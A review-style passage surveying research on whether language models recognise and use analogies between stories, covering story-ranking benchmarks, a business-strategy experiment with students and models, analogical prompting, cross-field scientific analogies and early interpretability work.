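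Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, tested how often text similarity alone picks the right story. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then chose the candidate whose numbers were closer to the source story's. This found the right story in 78% of the far problems. With the answer order balanced, GPT-4o got 82% and Llama 3.1 70B got 85%, the same as Webb and colleagues' students. Two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini (70%) and Llama 3.1 8B (65%), did worse than the BERT comparison. A score of around 80% on these stories is therefore weak evidence that a model has matched the causes in the two stories. The students probably weren't relying on text similarity, since the problems they found hard were not the ones on which BERT's comparison was close or wrong.

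Inani and colleagues then had each model write hints about a problem before answering it. In the hints for the revenge story, the model wrote that the events of Story B seemed out of order. With hints, GPT-4o's score rose to 89% and Llama 3.1 70B's to 92%, so the better models of 2024 could outperform the students if they first wrote about how the stories compared.

The models still had trouble with a few problems that people found easier. In one, a mockingbird sings all summer and, when it gets cold, sings for a squirrel, hoping for seeds. The squirrel refuses because she dislikes the song. In the correct match, a mother refuses her son a loan because his gift is junk. In the incorrect one, she complains that he has been wasting his time while she worked, which is the moral of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper. The mockingbird story is so similar to that fable that the models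 may have chosen the story with the familiar moral over the one that matches the squirrel's reason for refusing.

### Ranking five stories

When two candidates are equally similar to the source on the surface, a solver's choice between them cannot show whether it would prefer surface similarity or causal similarity if the two conflicted. Combs, Bihl and colleagues set up this conflict in *Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies* (2025). In April 2024, they asked 13 models to rank five candidates for each of 16 sources from the same collection. The texts are about a paragraph each, which is long only compared with word pairs.

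| Candidate | Shares with the source | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | Characters, events and causes | 1 |
| B | Events and causes | 2 |
| C | Events | 4 |
| D | Characters and events | 3 |
| E | Characters | 5 |

GPT-4 did best, with 70% of its ranks correct, followed by GPT-4o with 69%. These figures mean little, because Combs and colleagues always listed the candidates in the order A to E. A model that repeated the list would have got A, B and E right and scored 60%, matching Gemini Pro in third place and beating the other ten models.

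The models often ranked D too high. GPT-4 put it above B in 12 of the 16 sets, and Claude 3 Sonnet ranked it second in 14. D came fourth in the list, so the models must have moved it up past a story with the right causes, most likely because D shares the source's characters. The students in the 1993 study showed the opposite preference when they rated the stories. So in 2024, leading models that could usually pick the right story from a matched pair still gave surface similarity too much weight when it conflicted with causal similarity.

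Combs and colleagues also used a second collection of 28 problems, each with one right story among three. GPT-4o did best with 46%, where guessing would give 33%, and nine of the 13 models scored below 33%. Answer order probably explains much of this poor performance too. The right story was always second or third, so any model that tended to choose the first would score below chance. Mixtral got none of the 28 right, which would be unlikely without that tendency.

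### Larger collections

A few odd stories can easily sway results from 18 sources. The stories may also be in models' training data, since researchers have shared them for years. Several groups have therefore built larger collections.

Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *StoryAnalogy*, collected 24,388 pairs of very short stories, usually two sentences each. Analogies are rare in ordinary text, so they had a version of GPT-3.5 write the pairs and paid people to rate each pair from 0 to 3 on two scales, one for the similarity of the things mentioned and one for the similarity of the relations. They combined the ratings into an analogy score:

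analogy score = relation similarity / (1 + entity similarity)

A stream that becomes a river and a child who becomes an adult got 2.8 for relations and 0.6 for entities, for a score of 1.75. Two descriptions of a man's broken memories got 3.0 and 2.7, but scored only 0.81 because they are near-paraphrases of each other. The formula's weakness is that a poor analogy can score about the same as an excellent match between two similar stories. A student who learns from a book and a cat that improves its hunting by chasing a mouse got 1.4 and 0.8, for a score of 0.78.

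In a multiple-choice test with four candidates, ChatGPT got about 30% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while people got more than 85%. This was the strongest early evidence that language models could not recognise analogies in prose, but it concerns models from 2023. The questions are also flawed because the right answer often copies the grammar of the source, as Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*. For example, "The judge made a sentence for the crime" goes with "The doctor made a diagnosis of the disease". In a preliminary test, they converted each story into a graph of its sentences' meaning, compared the graphs, and got about 60% right. This shows that a program with no grasp of the wider story could score twice as high as ChatGPT. It doesn't prove that grammar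 alone is enough, because the graphs also record who does what to whom.

In 2024, Ye and colleagues released AnaloBench, in which a model has to find the most analogous story in a bank. According to Combs and colleagues, the benchmark varies the length of the stories and the number in the bank. A larger bank makes the test more like real matching, because the model has to pick the right story from among more wrong ones.

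The other large collection from 2024, by Sourati and colleagues, is ARN (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives). Its stories come from online workers who wrote short narratives to illustrate proverbs, and two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same one. Each of its 1,096 problems has a source, an analogy and a distractor, which is a story that illustrates a different proverb. Analogies and distractors can each be near or far. The easiest problems combine a near analogy with a far distractor. The hardest combine a far analogy with a near distractor, as in this one for "Hindsight is always twenty-twenty":

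- *Source*: A new chief executive impulsively decides to go after a small startup. Months later, the company discovers that the deal would bring little benefit and that the bid is costing a fortune.
- *Far analogy*: Someone looks back on having burned the turkey several times by putting too much oil in the fryer.
- *Near distractor*: A new chief executive decides to change the chip in a laptop, then realises that the company will have to design a whole new laptop.

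Khojasteh and colleagues report that in early tests on such collections, language models matched people on near analogies but often did worse than guessing on far ones. Lewis and Mitchell report that people beat every model in the ARN study, by an especially large margin on far analogies.

### Ranking 20 stories

More recent models do much better. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) turned ARN into a ranking task. They gave each model a source story and 20 candidates in random order, and asked it to score each candidate from 0 to 10. The correct candidates illustrate the same proverb as the source. Correct candidates and distractors both include near and far stories, so ranking by surface similarity would not work well.

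The main measure is mean average precision. At each right story in the model's ranking, one calculates what share of the stories up to and including that one are right. Suppose three of the 20 candidates are right and the model ranks them first, third and fourth. The shares are then 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. A perfect ranking gets 1. The mean average precision is the average of these scores over all the sources.

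| Model | Mean average precision | How often a right story scored above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 49% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 45% |

The Llama models' scores are probably due to chance rather than weak ability. A random ranking would put a right story above a wrong one 50% of the time, and if five of the 20 candidates were right, its average precision would be 0.35.

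GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were far above chance. McGovern and colleagues don't report near and far analogies separately, so surface similarity may explain some of this success, but probably not all of it. If half of the right stories were near analogies and GPT-5.2 always placed those above the wrong stories, it would still have to place far analogies above the wrong stories in about 78% of comparisons to reach 89% overall. The study has no human ranking for comparison, so we don't know whether most people would score above or below 0.82.

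McGovern and colleagues chose ranking because they found the older format, with one source and two candidates, "trivially solvable" in preliminary experiments. They don't say which models solved it or how well. Their finding is consistent with the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude, but not with those of the small Llama models, which could not reliably tell a right story from a wrong one.

### What a probe found inside the small models

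A model might represent an analogy internally without being able to use it in an answer. McGovern and colleagues looked for this with *probes*, small programs trained to detect a property from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They could probe only the Llama models, whose internal numbers are open to inspection. Each probe received the numbers for two stories and learned to give higher scores to pairs with the same proverb.

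The best probe reached a mean average precision of 0.35, no better than the same models achieved when asked directly. Measuring how close the two sets of activations were, without a probe, gave 0.32. The choice of layer made little difference. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the models represent analogies between narratives only weakly. Since 0.35 may be no better than chance, the probes may have found no useful information.

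They found a very different pattern on a second task, which used phrases from 80 Latin sermons by Augustine. Given one phrase, the solver has to find others in the same sermon with a parallel form, as in "strength might be weakened, health might be wounded". A probe on the smallest Llama model scored 0.93, but the same model scored only 0.18 when asked directly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 when asked.

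The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 may be largely due to information about where each phrase stood in the sermon. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a rule that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The numbers given to the probe came from the whole sermon and may have included information about position, whereas the prompts listed the phrases in random order. The small model may therefore have encoded little more than where each phrase was. Even if it encoded more, the result concerns the style of short phrases, and the probes gave no sign of hidden ability with stories.

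### Why another study still found weak far analogies

A month earlier, Khojasteh and colleagues had reported that language models still struggle with far analogies in ARN. They tested only Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are about the size of the larger Llama model that performed at chance for McGovern and colleagues. The two studies therefore mostly agree. Small models fail to recognise far analogies, and the high scores come from much larger models that Khojasteh and colleagues did not test. A separate score for GPT-5.2 on far analogies is needed to settle whether much larger models struggle with them too. Donvito and Lieto wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet systematically assessed analogy in models such as GPT-5.2.

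Khojasteh and colleagues also tried to help the small models by dividing the work. Their system, YARN, has a language model split each story into events and describe each event in more general terms. For instance, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "workload". A separate program then pairs the events of the two stories one to one, as structure-mapping requires, and adds up how similar the paired descriptions are. YARN chooses the candidate with the highest total. The table shows the share of correct choices between two candidates, so guessing would give 50%.

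| Method | Qwen, near | Qwen, far | Llama, near | Llama, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compares the events and answers at once | 52% | 52% | 76% | 42% |
| Model reasons in words first | 79% | 42% | 75% | 41% |
| Program pairs the original events | 67% | 24% | 66% | 20% |
| Program pairs the general descriptions | 67% | 46% | 64% | 46% |

General descriptions nearly doubled Qwen's score on far analogies and more than doubled Llama's, but only from far below chance to just below it. When the program used the original events, the distractors' surface similarity led it to the wrong story about three times out of four. General descriptions removed most of that misleading information but didn't supply enough of the information needed to identify the analogous story. One reason is that the program measures similarity by vocabulary, so it can rate "reward for hard work" and "rejection after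 hard work" as a good match even though they mean opposite things.

Only the most extreme form of abstraction, in which the model reduced each story to a single phrase, took Qwen above chance on every combination of near and far stories. A single phrase leaves no events to pair, so the system is comparing two summaries.

### What a shared proverb leaves out

The success of one-phrase summaries suggests that ARN rewards finding the moral of each story rather than mapping one story onto another. Khojasteh and colleagues make this criticism themselves. They found ARN pairs that count as analogous because the stories end the same way, regardless of what happened before, and others that illustrate a proverb with opposite cases, such as a story about faithful children and one about unfaithful children. Many of these pairs would not count as analogies under structure-mapping.

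The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Without reasoning first, Qwen got 88% of near analogies right when asked to compare the messages of two stories, but only 52% when asked to map the events. On far analogies it was close to chance with either wording. A model can evidently recognise that two stories make the same point without being able to say which event corresponds to which.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In the distractor for the hindsight example, a chief executive makes a decision and then discovers that it will take far more work than he expected. A solver who compared causes could reasonably prefer that story to the one about the turkey, but that answer would be wrong under ARN's labels. A score below 100% may therefore be partly due to the labels.

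The high scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are still good evidence that some models can look past the surface of a story, which earlier ones often failed to do. Ranking 20 candidates also involves more matching than any of the puzzles in the earlier sections. But the drone maker's choice depends on details that a moral omits. The razor business and the jet-engine scheme both illustrate that a steady income can be worth more than a single sale. They differ in who pays for the upkeep, and two stories that differed only in that could easily illustrate the same proverb.

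## Experiments in which the solver must find and choose the analogy

In a story test, the solver only has to choose a story. A manager also has to draw a decision from the comparison she chooses, and she has no guarantee that the right one is on a list. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam) describes an experiment closer to her situation, in which 199 business students and eight language models received two stories, followed by a business problem that only one of the stories helps to solve. An earlier version, *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025), reported the results for the students and GPT-4, and it contains some of the most informative numbers.

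### Beams, dolphins and two business problems

The first story is the tumour problem with its converging-beams solution. In the second, shipwrecked sailors come home and say that dolphins nudged them towards an island. Marine biologists later discover that dolphins nudge people in all directions, but sailors nudged away from the island never come back to tell anyone.

The solver then gets one of two problems:

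- *The factory problem*: A factory on the coast can no longer afford to bring in its supplies by sea. Neither the roads nor the railway can carry everything it needs, there is little room to build, and an airport is out of the question. What could the managers do?
- *The training problem*: A company tries out a training programme in its marketing department. Employees volunteer for it and can quit whenever they like. Those who finish report that their productivity rose by an average of 23%. The company makes the training compulsory for everyone, and productivity falls by 8%. How could this have happened?

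The radiation story matches the factory problem. Both have a causal schema that Sen and colleagues call "split and converge". No single path can take the whole load, so the solver divides it among several paths that meet at the destination. For the factory, this means bringing some supplies by road and some by rail.

The dolphin story is analogous to the training problem because both involve survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing a conclusion only from cases that lasted long enough to be counted.

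| | Dolphin story | Training problem |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to everyone | Dolphins nudge sailors in all directions | The training helps some employees and wastes the time of others |
| Who drops out | Sailors nudged out to sea | Employees who get nothing from it |
| Who remains to report | Sailors nudged towards an island | Employees who finish |
| False conclusion | Dolphins rescue sailors | The training will help everyone |

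Both are far analogies, and the strongest surface similarity is between a story and the wrong problem, since the dolphins and the factory both involve the sea. Gick and Holyoak's students in 1980 did not face a misleading similarity like this.

Every solver summarised both stories before working on one problem. The researchers told 92 students that they could use one of the stories, but not which one, and gave 107 no hint. They also asked solvers which stories they had used. Five of the models answer straight away (GPT-4, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B), and three reason at length first (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 3 mini and o3-mini). Each model tried each problem 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, for 512 responses in all.

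### How many solved the problems

The table gives the share of solvers who found the intended solution. The figures for GPT-4 come from the 2025 version, in which people scored the answers.

| | Factory, no hint | Factory, hint | Training, no hint | Training, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3 of 48 (6%) | 4 of 46 (9%) | 12 of 59 (20%) | 17 of 46 (37%) |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |

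The hint made no real difference to the students who had the factory problem. It nearly doubled the success rate on the training problem, but with groups this small, a difference of that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Sen and colleagues point out that students in Gick and Holyoak's 1983 experiment did better, and suggest that having to choose between two stories was part of the reason. That may be so, but the problems also differed. A group that read only the right story would have separated the two explanations. The factory text also mentions finding a site for a new supply centre, which may have led some students to think about where to build instead of how to divide the load.

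GPT-4's results on the factory problem resemble those of Gick and Holyoak's students, who mostly failed to use the fortress story until someone told them it might help. GPT-4 had both stories in its prompt the whole time and could apply the radiation story to the factory, but it almost never did so without a hint. It needed no hint on the training problem, probably because survivorship bias is a well-known idea that a model can learn from other texts and apply without the dolphin story.

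Of the eight models in the 2026 article, those that reason at length solved 60% to 100% of the problems when given the hint. With the same hint, most of the others solved 10% to 50% of the factory problems and 20% to 80% of the training problems. DeepSeek V3 did better than the rest of that group on the factory problems, and GPT-4 came close to the reasoning models. By 2025, even small reasoning models solved these problems far more often than business students did.

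### Claiming the right story and the wrong one

A solver can find the solution without using a story, and can use a story without finding the solution. Sen and colleagues therefore counted separately how often solvers claimed to have used each story. These are the counts for the students who got no hint:

| | Right story for the problem: claimed | Right story: not claimed | Wrong story for the problem: claimed | Wrong story: not claimed |
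|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation story | 3 | 45 | 4 | 55 |
| Dolphin story | 13 | 46 | 0 | 48 |

*Precision* is the share of claimed analogies that are right, and *recall* is the share of right analogies that the solver claimed. For the radiation story, precision is 3/(3 + 4) = 43% and recall is 3/(3 + 45) = 6%. For the dolphin story, precision is 13/(13 + 0) = 100% and recall is 13/(13 + 46) = 22%. *Matching accuracy* is the share of all cases that the solver got right, either by claiming the right story or by not claiming the wrong one. It is 58/107 = 54% for the radiation story and 61/107 = 57% for the dolphin story.

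Matching accuracy is not very useful here because a student who never claimed the radiation story would have been right in 59 of 107 cases (55%), slightly more often than the real students. The other two measures are more informative, but they are based on few claims, and the precision of 43% comes from seven students.

Adding the two stories together gives steadier figures. Each solver had one right story and one wrong story to claim or leave alone.

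| | Claimed the right story | Claimed the wrong story | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no hint | 16 of 107 | 4 of 107 | 80% | 15% |
| Students, hint | 30 of 92 | 12 of 92 | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-4, no hint | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Undefined | 0% |
| GPT-4, hint | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 51% | 100% |

The study's main finding is that GPT-4, when given a hint, never missed the right story but also claimed the wrong one in all but one of its trials. Students usually missed the right story but seldom claimed the wrong one. Sen and colleagues found perfect recall with the hint in nearly all of the newer models too. They suspect that a model treats the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy, even when no good one is available. The hint seems to have had some of the same effect on the students, raising their rate of false claims from 4% to 13%.

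Sen and colleagues conclude that models are good at retrieval and weaker at matching. The conclusion about matching is well supported for GPT-4, whose claims hardly depended on which problem it was given. The conclusion about retrieval is doubtful, because the prompt contained only two stories, and a solver that claims both gets perfect recall without having retrieved anything. The condition without a hint tests retrieval better, and recall there was near zero for every model except Gemma 3, which had 100%.

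The comparison of precision without a hint is also misleading, because GPT-4's score of zero doesn't reflect any false claims. Sen and colleagues report that most models had a precision near zero in this condition, compared with at least 40% for the students. But GPT-4 made no claims without a hint, so its precision was 0/0, which Puranam and colleagues recorded as zero by convention.

With the hint, the reasoning models' precision rose to as much as 90%, and Grok 3 mini had both higher precision and higher recall than the students on the dolphin story. The view that models accept analogies too readily while people are more careful therefore fits GPT-4 much better than the best newer models.

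Mistral 7B's published matching accuracy of 80% to 100% is hard to reconcile with its zero precision and zero recall. Sen and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to its rejection of wrong stories. But each story is the right one in half of a model's trials, so a model that never identifies the right story can't be accurate more than 50% of the time. Perhaps they counted a story as right only when the model's answer had used that story's schema, which would leave a weak model like Mistral with few right stories to miss. If so, the percentages for the eight models aren't strictly comparable with those for the students. The counts for GPT-4 in the table above don't have this problem.

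### False analogies that make sense

Human coders read all the responses given after a hint and looked for cases in which the wrong story had shaped the answer. They found 84 among the 256 responses from models and sorted 82 of them into errors based on surface similarity and errors based on a causal pattern that did not fit the problem. In errors of the first kind, GPT-4 took the dolphins as a reason to consider underwater drones for transporting goods, and one student suggested finding inspiration in sea animals.

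Between 50% and 100% of the reasoning models' errors relied on a causal pattern that did not fit, a larger share than for the students or the other models. One recurring error was to apply the radiation story to the training problem and conclude that the company should have replaced its single programme with a different one for each department, as the doctor had split one strong beam into several smaller ones. Sen and colleagues describe such answers as internally coherent but wrong. They are also harder to catch than an answer about underwater drones, because a manager can see at once that drones are irrelevant to her problem but would have to work through the causes to find the flaw in the advice about departments.

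The advice isn't absurd, either. A treatment can help its target but harm whatever surrounds it, just as a course can help volunteers but waste everyone else's time. This explains why productivity fell, but the question was why the trial had looked so promising, which the dolphin story does explain. The radiation story is therefore the worse match, though not a completely wrong one. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that real analogies are better or worse by degrees, and say they scored each pairing as right or wrong to keep the experiment manageable.

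The boundary between the two kinds of error also seems unclear. In the 2025 version, GPT-4 compared the compulsory training to radiation that harms healthy tissue. The coders attributed this to surface similarity, but they classed a student's nearly identical comparison as structural. GPT-4 also said that employees who expected no benefit from the trial could opt out of it, which is most of the correct explanation, even though GPT-4 attributed it to the wrong story.

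### Doubts about claims and scores

Solvers' reports of which stories they used are an unreliable guide to what they did. Without a hint, GPT-4 solved the training problem in 14 of 15 trials but never said it had used the dolphin story. It may not have needed the story, or it may have used it without saying so. Among the students with a hint, 12 said they had used the radiation story for the factory problem, but only four students in the group solved it. At least eight of the 12 had picked the right story but failed to turn it into the right solution. They failed at mapping or inference, which a test that only checked their choice of story would not have detected.

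The researchers also asked the models which story had been more useful. The answers would measure matching more directly than precision does. A model that uses both stories but says the right one was more useful has chosen correctly, yet the main analysis counts it as making one correct claim and one false one.

In the 2026 article, GPT-5 scored the solutions by how closely each answer matched the steps of the intended schema and their order. Sen and colleagues say that coding 512 responses by hand would have been slow and subjective, and that GPT-5 agreed with earlier human coding on 82% of the students' answers and up to 93% of the models'. The 82% is weak evidence that GPT-5 scored students accurately, because only 36 of the 199 students solved their problem by the human count, and a scorer that marked every student wrong would also have agreed 82% of the time. The students' success rates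 are identical in the two versions, so the published comparison may set human scores for students against GPT-5's scores for models. A long, orderly answer that covers many possibilities may also match more steps of a schema than a few lines a student wrote in six minutes. But the gap between 9% and 100% on the factory problem can't be due to GPT-5, because people scored both of those results.

The 512 responses are weaker evidence than 512 independent responses would be, because they come from eight models and four prompts, and repeated runs of one model on one prompt tend to be alike. Sen and colleagues therefore advise caution about their own error bars. With only two problems, any difference between them could be due to a detail of the wording. The tumour problem was also probably in GPT-4's training data, as Puranam and colleagues note.

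Sen and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot, and the models they tested are now old. GPT-5 existed when they analysed the responses, but they used it only for scoring. Their students were also beginners in strategy, so executives might have recognised survivorship bias more often.

### Who should do the filtering

Sen and colleagues recommend that models suggest analogies and managers decide which ones fit. They argue that false analogies tend to do more harm than missed ones. A colleague may still think of a good analogy that a manager misses, but if she announces a bad one, the company may act on it. As an example, they mention Kodak, which built a successful film business on the razor-and-blade model but then wrongly treated digital images as another kind of film.

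With a hint, students missed the right story 67% of the time and claimed the wrong one 13% of the time, while GPT-4's rates were 0% and 97%. These rates allow a rough comparison of the harm done by each. If a missed analogy does harm M and a false one does harm F, GPT-4's errors do less harm on average than those of the more cautious students only when 0.97F < 0.67M + 0.13F. For that to hold, a missed analogy must do at least about a quarter more harm than a false one.

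However, the experiment gives little reason to think that people would be good filters. The students with a hint were in the position that the recommendation gives managers. They had two candidates and knew that one could help, but two-thirds of them did not claim the right one. People who filtered this way would discard most of the good suggestions, and some of the reasoning models filtered better. Sen and colleagues did not test people and models together, but they name this as a next step.

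### Asking a model for its own examples

All of these solvers had the right source in front of them. A model that has to recall a source from its training faces a search more like the drone maker's. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced analogical prompting, the best-known way of asking a model to do this. The prompt tells the model to recall a few relevant problems, solve them, and then solve the given problem.

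In one example, an airline has three steak meals and three fish meals for a crew of six, and the task is to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first recalled three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container without replacement. It then multiplied 3/6 by 2/5 and correctly answered 1/5. This is a real analogy because the source and target share their mathematics, but finding it took little searching, since drawing marbles from a bag is a standard example in probability lessons.

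The method raised accuracy by an average of about four percentage points over other ways of prompting. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 37.3% with the method, up from 33.9% with an instruction to think step by step.

One of the programming problems asks for the point at which a sequence of ones and twos divides into two parts with equal products. When GPT-3.5 recalled examples straight away, it tended to produce problems about palindromes, which are similar only in that they involve sequences. When it first had to name the main idea and write a short tutorial on it, the model recalled problems about running products, which call for the same method. Like the people in the memory experiments, it recalled by surface similarity unless something directed it to the structure. Writing the tutorial first raised GPT-3.5's success rate on the programming problems from 13%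 to 15%, and GPT-4's from 17% to 19%.

A higher score doesn't prove that the model used the analogy. Yasunaga and colleagues inspected 50 problems that a model had solved with this method and found that the recalled examples were irrelevant or had wrong solutions in 15 of them. They also inspected 50 problems that the model had failed to solve, and in 28 of those the examples were relevant and correct.

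In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested whether the relevance of the recalled problems matters by changing a few words of the prompt. They asked GPT-3.5 to recall random problems from the same subject, random problems from other subjects, or biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works, instead of relevant problems. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on the original problems.

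| Examples the model recalled | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Five tasks in logic, time and sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Random, same type | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Random, other types | 76.3% | 34.1% | 56.4% |
| Biology | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

Relevant examples gave the best average on the logic tasks but the worst results in mathematics, where an example about photosynthesis helped more than a similar problem. Qin and colleagues traced the poor mathematics results to mistakes in the examples. A problem similar to a hard problem is usually hard too, and GPT-3.5 solved only 62% of the relevant competition-style problems it recalled, compared with 86% of the random ones. They conclude that how much an example helps depends on its accuracy and not its relevance.

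However, relevance helped on competition mathematics in one of their own checks, which replaced GPT-3.5's solutions to the examples it had recalled with mostly correct ones from GPT-4. Accuracy then rose from 37.0% to 44.4% with relevant examples, but only from 39.2% to 40.0% with random mathematics examples. On school mathematics, the two kinds of example gave almost the same results. So relevance may well help with hard problems as long as the recalled solution is right. A manager can similarly recall a company that resembles her own but be mistaken about why it succeeded.

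Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and most of the relevant examples were near analogies, in which one mathematics problem helps with another.

### Borrowing methods from distant fields

In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to find far analogies for 50 open research problems in biomedicine. The model first listed the objects in a problem and the relations between them, and proposed a problem in another field with the same relations. It then looked for a method that people in that field already use.

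For a problem about an implant that releases a cancer drug, a model proposed a leaking underground storage tank as an analogy. The implant corresponds to the tank, the drug to the contaminant and the healthy tissue to protected water. In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads through uneven material while other processes carry some of it away. The model suggested borrowing a computer simulation of groundwater pollution. The analogy satisfies Gentner's rules fairly well, since the relations carry over and attributes such as the drug's benefit and the pollutant's harm don't need to match.

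The researchers compared this procedure with two simpler ones. One asked the model for a solution with no mention of other fields. The other had it name some other fields and search them for solutions, without building an analogy first. To measure variety, they used the Vendi score, which compares every solution with every other and estimates how many really different ones there are. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of solutions, the score is

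exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Identical solutions would score 1 however many there were, and 150 completely different ones would score 150. In a separate prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each idea was new, given the ten most similar papers from a search.

| | No mention of other fields | Search of other fields | Analogy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of 150 solutions | 5.8 | 8.3 | About 16 |
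| New ideas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| New ideas, GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| New ideas, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

The first column shows that the three models together produced the equivalent of about six different solutions when asked for one 150 times. Telling them to look in other fields increased this variety only a little, while building an analogy first roughly doubled it.

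Four biomedical researchers compared 50 pairs of solutions, with two of them judging each pair. They found the solution from the analogy more novel than the one from the plain search of other fields 78% of the time, but they considered only 67% of the solutions from analogies reasonable, compared with 86% of the others. They also barely agreed on which solutions from analogies were reasonable, with an agreement of 0.155 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

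The quality of the mappings is even less certain. Claude rated how well the objects in each analogy corresponded, and its ratings were about as high for the simpler procedures as for the new one. When people compared pairs of analogies on the same question, they agreed with Claude 60% of the time and with each other slightly less often than expected by chance. They agreed with Claude far more often (89%) about which of two analogies came from a more distant field. Shen and colleagues have therefore shown that models can find distant sources when asked, which people find hard, but not that models can tell which of those sources fit.

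### Four borrowed methods put to work

Unlike most researchers in this area, Shen and colleagues tested some of the ideas. For each of four problems, they chose one promising suggestion, had a coding agent turn it into a working program, and compared the program with published methods.

- *How cells respond to a chemical.* The analogy was with consumers who respond differently to the same economic policy, and the borrowed method divides a population into subgroups. Combined with an existing method, it cut the error in predicting the spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13. It predicted the average response about as well as before.
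- *Which cells are signalling to each other.* The analogy was with a radio receiver that accepts a signal only if it stands out from the background noise. The resulting program beat all 14 published methods on one of two measures.
- *How the two halves of a mouse's brain influence each other.* The analogy was with traffic between communication networks. The borrowed method agreed fairly well with the existing one, with a correlation of 0.73, and predicted the mouse's behaviour about equally well.
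- *How short strands of genetic material behave as drugs.* The analogy was with chess, in which the value of a piece depends on its square. A simple program that used this idea along with standard features set new records on two of six datasets under each of two ways of dividing the data, but most of the margins were small.

The chess analogy is the most surprising of the four, and it partly holds. Chess programs keep a table of what each piece is worth on each square, and a motif in a genetic strand can likewise matter more in one position than in another. The programs also shift gradually from an opening table to an endgame table, and the borrowed version shifts between a table for the ends of the strand and one for its centre. Here the mapping fails, because being near the end of a strand is itself a position, while the stage of a game is separate from the square a piece stands on. The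 mapping failed in a similar way when Guo's model compared a battery material to a data centre, but the chess-inspired method still worked reasonably well.

It is therefore unclear how much the analogies contributed. Dividing a population into subgroups and comparing a signal with noise are general statistical techniques, and a model could have suggested either one without mentioning consumers or radios. Shen and colleagues compared their programs with published methods but not with programs built from the models' ordinary suggestions, so the gains might have come from a capable coding agent trying a sensible idea. They also tested only one chosen idea per problem, so we don't know how many of the others would have failed.

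A high failure rate may be acceptable for this kind of work. Generating an analogy cost about two cents per problem, and researchers can quickly detect a bad one with a benchmark, so they can use a model that proposes many sources and matches them poorly. The drone maker has no benchmark, so she will find out whether the jet-engine scheme was the right one to follow only after she has changed her prices. By then, a false analogy will have cost her far more than it cost to generate.

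## Evidence from the models' internal representations

Researchers have examined the internal workings of open models to learn whether a model uses the same process for puzzles and prose, which test scores can't show. They have traced in some detail how these models complete made-up patterns and word pairs, but have studied stories much less.

### Probing and patching

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a separate list of numbers for each token, called its *activation*. Part of the update comes from *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models in these studies, has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

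If a probe like those McGovern and colleagues trained on stories succeeds on new examples, the model contains the information the probe detects, but it may never use that information.

*Patching* tests whether an activation affects a model's answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as expected. Suppose one prompt asks for the opposite of "big" and another asks for a synonym. If copying one attention head's output from the second run into the first changes the answer from "small" to "large", that output affects which relation the model applies. A related test, *ablation*, removes a component and checks whether the model can still do the task. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from two specialists, Heimersheim and Nanda, that patching shows a causal contribution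 in one set-up and doesn't explain a model's whole method.

### Three stages behind a made-up rule

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used puzzles made from arbitrary scraps of text:

```
iac     ilege   iac
ptest   yi      ptest
ks      ixe     ?
```

The last item in each row repeats the first, so the answer is ks. The researchers call this pattern ABA. In ABB puzzles, the last item repeats the second. Llama 3.1 70B solved 95% of such puzzles.

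Yang and colleagues argue that the model works in three stages. Heads in early layers compare the tokens in a row and label them by role, A or B. Heads in middle layers use the finished rows to predict which role comes next. Heads in late layers then find the token with that role in the unfinished row.

To test the first stage, they used a second prompt with the opposite rule but the same answer:

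```
ilege   iac     iac
yi      ptest   ptest
ixe     ks      ?
```

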